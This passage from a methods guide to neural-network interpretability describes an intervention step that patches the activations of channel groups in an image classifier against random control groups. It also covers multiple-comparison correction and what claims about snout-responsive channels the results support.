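7. **Intervene on the third set.** Replace the group's activations with those from images without animals, and do the same for 99 random groups of equal size and similar activity. Stop if five or more random groups lower accuracy on dogs as much, unless ablating correlated channels outside the group reveals compensation.

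Step 7 is practical only for a few groups chosen in advance. If the analyst tested all 60 groups and only one had a real effect, that group would need a p-value below 0.05/60 to pass the correction. Getting a p-value that small takes about 1,200 random groups.

A result that passes every step supports a claim such as "these nine channels respond to snouts, and replacing their activations lowers accuracy on dogs more than replacing those of similar channels". If there is no match in step 6, the claim should name the particular network. If the analyst skips step 7, the result supports only the claim that the channels respond to snouts.
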